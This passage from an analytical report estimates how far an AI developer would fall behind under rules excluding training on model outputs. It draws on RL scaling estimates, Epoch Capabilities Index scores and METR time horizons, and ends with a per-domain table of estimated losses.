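RL still improved models for little extra compute at first because developers had used so little compute on it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL compute between o1 and o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that gains from RL would stop being available for little extra compute after perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5.

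Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this but disputes the 10,000x figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes are based on only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study of RL scaling, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute, though the experiments were far smaller than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the compute budget, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks.

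The reply's most important point for exclusion is that RL also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. It cites many of the long software tasks used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. No exchange rate between RL and inference can apply to these tasks. The 20-step task considered earlier shows how inference alone can be insufficient even when a model already has some skill at every step.

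The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. This rise counts against assuming that RL had little left to add when Ord wrote. His claim about slopes could still be right, because developers may have increased RL spending, improved their methods or pretrained better base models.

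Exclusion would probably also affect prices, which benchmark scores don't measure. In its reply, Epoch estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Developers lower prices partly by training small models on the reasoning of large ones. Lineage exclusion would forbid a developer from doing this with its own large models, so it would probably have to charge more for the same ability.

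### From compute to months

A compute-equivalent gain becomes a delay once we assume how fast a developer can make up the difference. If pretraining compute grows by a factor g each year, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor a each year, a gain of G is worth

12 × ln G / ln(g × a) months.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, losing a tenfold gain would cause a delay of about 17 months. If better algorithms add a further 3x a year, the delay falls to about 10 months.

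| Compute-equivalent gain | Delay at 5x compute growth | Delay with 3x algorithmic progress added |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10x | 17 months | 10 months |
| 30x | 25 months | 15 months |
| 100x | 34 months | 20 months |

Compute growth is the more certain of the two rates. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year, which would put the delay for a tenfold gain at 15 to 20 months without algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2x to 6x a year for algorithms. Combined with 5x compute growth, that would make the delay 8 to 12 months.

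Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ more widely. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the compute that different models needed to reach the same ability. Its median estimate is around 10x a year, but individual estimates range from 2x to 400x, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7x a year, but the paper finds that it could be only 20-fold for small training runs, or about 1.35x a year. Most of the progress it measured came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. A developer waiting for better algorithms to replace RL can't count on another change that large arriving in time.

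The conversion also assumes that the developer can use the extra compute effectively. Under the standard scaling rule, a tenfold increase in compute requires about three times as much text. A developer under total exclusion would have to find all of that text in human writing. Ho and Berg make the related point that very large gains can imply pretraining runs for which there isn't enough data.

However, a developer that gives up RL can spend the money on pretraining instead. If RL had cost as much as pretraining, this would double the pretraining compute and reduce a tenfold loss to a fivefold one. The delay would then be 12 months if compute grows 5x a year, or 7 months if algorithmic progress is also counted. If RL had cost only a tenth as much as pretraining, moving the money would make almost no difference.

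### A check against the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI can be used to estimate the delay without converting anything into compute. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and a ten-point gap is meant to represent the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4 and o1 scores 142.7, a gap of 13.3 points.

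The best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year up to February 2025, while the best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At the faster rate, a gain of 13.3 points takes about 11 months, close to the lower of the two compute-based estimates. But a developer without reasoning RL would presumably progress at the slower rate and need about 27 months.

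That may be too pessimistic, because GPT-4o was not the best non-reasoning model available. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released a few days before o1, scored 135.2. Closing the remaining 7.5 points at 6 points a year would take 15 months. One to two years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay for the first generation of reasoning models, if the developer has no substitute.

METR's results allow a separate check on longer tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the data compiled by Epoch AI, the horizon is 9 minutes for GPT-4o and 39 minutes for o1, or just over two doublings. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling, so a gap of 13.3 points would imply slightly more than two and a half doublings. The two estimates agree fairly well, given that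 o1's horizon has a confidence interval of 18 to 84 minutes.

Several later models also come in versions with and without extended reasoning. The table gives their scores on Epoch's index:

| Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning | Scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | 129.4 and 142.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 133.1 and 139.7 | 6.6 |
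| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 139.0 and 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 140.6 and 146.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 143.6 and 158.7 | 15.1 |

These gaps are poor measures of how much capability an exclusion rule would remove, because reasoning RL also influenced the models in the left-hand column. DeepSeek-V3 learned from an internal R1 model, which is one reason Ho and Berg give for leaving the DeepSeek pair out of their calculation. Epoch AI's trends count every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including the Instruct and Instant versions here. The gaps of 5 to 7 points therefore probably understate the value of reasoning RL.

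The GPT-5.5 pair is the most recent and has the largest gap. OpenAI's naming suggests that the two models share a base model but doesn't prove it, and the Instant version may be smaller or trained differently. If they share a base, the gap includes the benefit of longer thinking as well as any difference in training. A clean test for 2026 would compare a base model with the same model after RL, at several answer lengths.

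### Why early comparisons may understate the loss

Developers have used far more RL since o1. Ord estimates that 1,000,000 times more RL compute gives about as much benefit as 100 times more pretraining compute, so each tenfold increase in RL is worth about 2.2x in pretraining. He thinks o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and GPT-5 perhaps ten times as much again. On those figures, the 10x gain for o1 would have grown to about 45x by GPT-5, equivalent to a delay of 28 months at 5x compute growth, or 17 months with algorithmic progress added. This inference combines Ord's exchange rates with Ho and Berg's estimate, so errors in either carry over. But it shows that the loss can keep growing even if Ord is right about diminishing returns.

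Trends point the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several ways of describing progress since 2023. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, the best fit was separate straight lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models. There was a one-off jump between the two lines, and progress was two to three times faster afterwards. A comparison from 2024 captures the jump but not the faster progress later.

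If the non-reasoning trend had continued at 6 points a year, the best non-reasoning model would have scored about 143 on the ECI in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, a lead of about 19 points, or just over three years of progress at that rate. This is an extrapolation, since developers largely stopped building frontier models without reasoning training. Such models might have improved faster with more money and research effort.

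Better base models may also gain more from RL. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues described the early part of RL training with the formula

R(C) = R_ref + B (log10 C − log10 C_ref),

where R is the score, C is the RL compute, and R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. B is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. For a given model size, B grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The study's mathematical language model showed a similar pattern. If frontier models behave similarly, the same RL run is worth more on a 2026 base model than it was on GPT-4o.

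The older baselines, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also trained on model outputs, and preference training or synthetic data probably contributed to their scores. Comparing them with reasoning models measures what reasoning training adds, but omits the capability a developer would lose by also removing those other model outputs. This omission matters mainly for lineage and total exclusion.

The trend-based estimates may also be too high. Epoch AI fitted a single break to the ECI and placed it in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Even the latest date in the 90% interval falls before that release, so something other than reasoning models may have contributed to the faster progress. Longer thinking, more RL and explicit reasoning also arrived within a few months of one another, which makes their effects hard to separate.

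The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears from the totals. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Epoch's other measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and developers have focused most of their RL.

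### Estimates by rule and domain

The size of this loss for a developer depends on which models it can copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, scored 157.3 on the ECI when it came out in July 2026. The best closed model had passed that score in March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. A developer under lineage exclusion that copied all of Kimi K3's capabilities would therefore be about four months behind the best closed models, plus the time the copying took.

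The true delay would probably be longer. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A frontier developer might offset some of this with a stronger base model and better filtering.

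Narrow exclusion can't reduce capability more than lineage exclusion does, because it allows everything that lineage exclusion allows. It also lets a developer train its next model on text from its existing reasoning models, so there should be little immediate loss. The developer would have more difficulty later, when those models are out of date and it can't run RL on their successors. Repeated rounds of filtering a frozen copy's answers might replace much of RL, but in published work the gains from further rounds ended quickly, and there is little evidence about how much more a well-funded developer could gain.

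The substitutes also depend on what other developers do. If every developer adopted lineage exclusion, nobody would produce better traces to copy, and the losses in mathematics, coding and agentic tasks would move towards those under total exclusion.

The table assumes that one developer adopts a rule now, trains its next models from scratch, keeps its budget and uses the best substitute the rule allows, while its rivals carry on as before. Losses are given as the delay about a year after adoption, where "small" means less than three months, "moderate" means three months to a year, and "large" means one to three years. The loss estimates and confidence levels are all inferences from the evidence in the last column, which comes mostly from smaller or older models. "Knowledge" means recalling facts. Difficult science questions also require reasoning, so the losses there should be closer to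 those in mathematics.

| Domain | Rule | Estimated loss | Best substitute | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Narrow | small | text from earlier in-house models | medium | RL did not make up for missing knowledge in the artificial arithmetic experiments |
| Knowledge | Lineage | small | pages rephrased by another developer's model | medium | small models from outside the lineage rephrase well |
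| Knowledge | Total | small to moderate | more human text and better filters | low | synthetic text weakened phi-4's recall, but rephrasing helps when human text is scarce |
| Writing | Narrow | small | a frozen copy's responses, ranked by people | low | reasoning training barely improved creative writing |
| Writing | Lineage | small | responses from people and from other developers' models | low | the same, though benchmarks measure writing poorly |
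| Writing | Total | moderate | responses written by people | low | Mistral Small 3 did well reportedly without RL or synthetic data, but learned rewards greatly improved R1's open-ended answers |
| Mathematics | Narrow | small to moderate | solutions from existing in-house reasoning models | medium | R1's second SFT stage matched R1-Zero on AIME, and RL still improved models trained on traces |
| Mathematics | Lineage | moderate | open models' reasoning traces | medium | traces from R1 replaced most of RL's gain for Mistral Medium 3 |
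| Mathematics | Total | large | more pretraining, and many samples where a verifier exists | medium | the 10x estimate, the ECI gaps and the failure of 50 human-written solutions |
| Coding | Narrow | small to moderate | programs from a frozen copy that pass tests | medium | filtered samples improve coding, and traces beat RL alone for Mistral Small 3 |
| Coding | Lineage | moderate | open models' traces, checked with tests | medium | the same comparison, and Kimi K3's four-month lag |
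| Coding | Total | large | human-written code, and many samples checked with tests | medium | Magistral's gains from RL and the faster trend for reasoning models |
| Long agentic tasks | Narrow | moderate | successful episodes from existing in-house models | low | long tasks need reliable steps, and there are few tests of substitutes for agentic RL |
| Long agentic tasks | Lineage | moderate to large | successful episodes from open models | low | open models may be further behind on such tasks than on benchmarks |
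| Long agentic tasks | Total | large, possibly more than three years | recordings of people's work on computers | low | o1's longer time horizon, and tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before RL |
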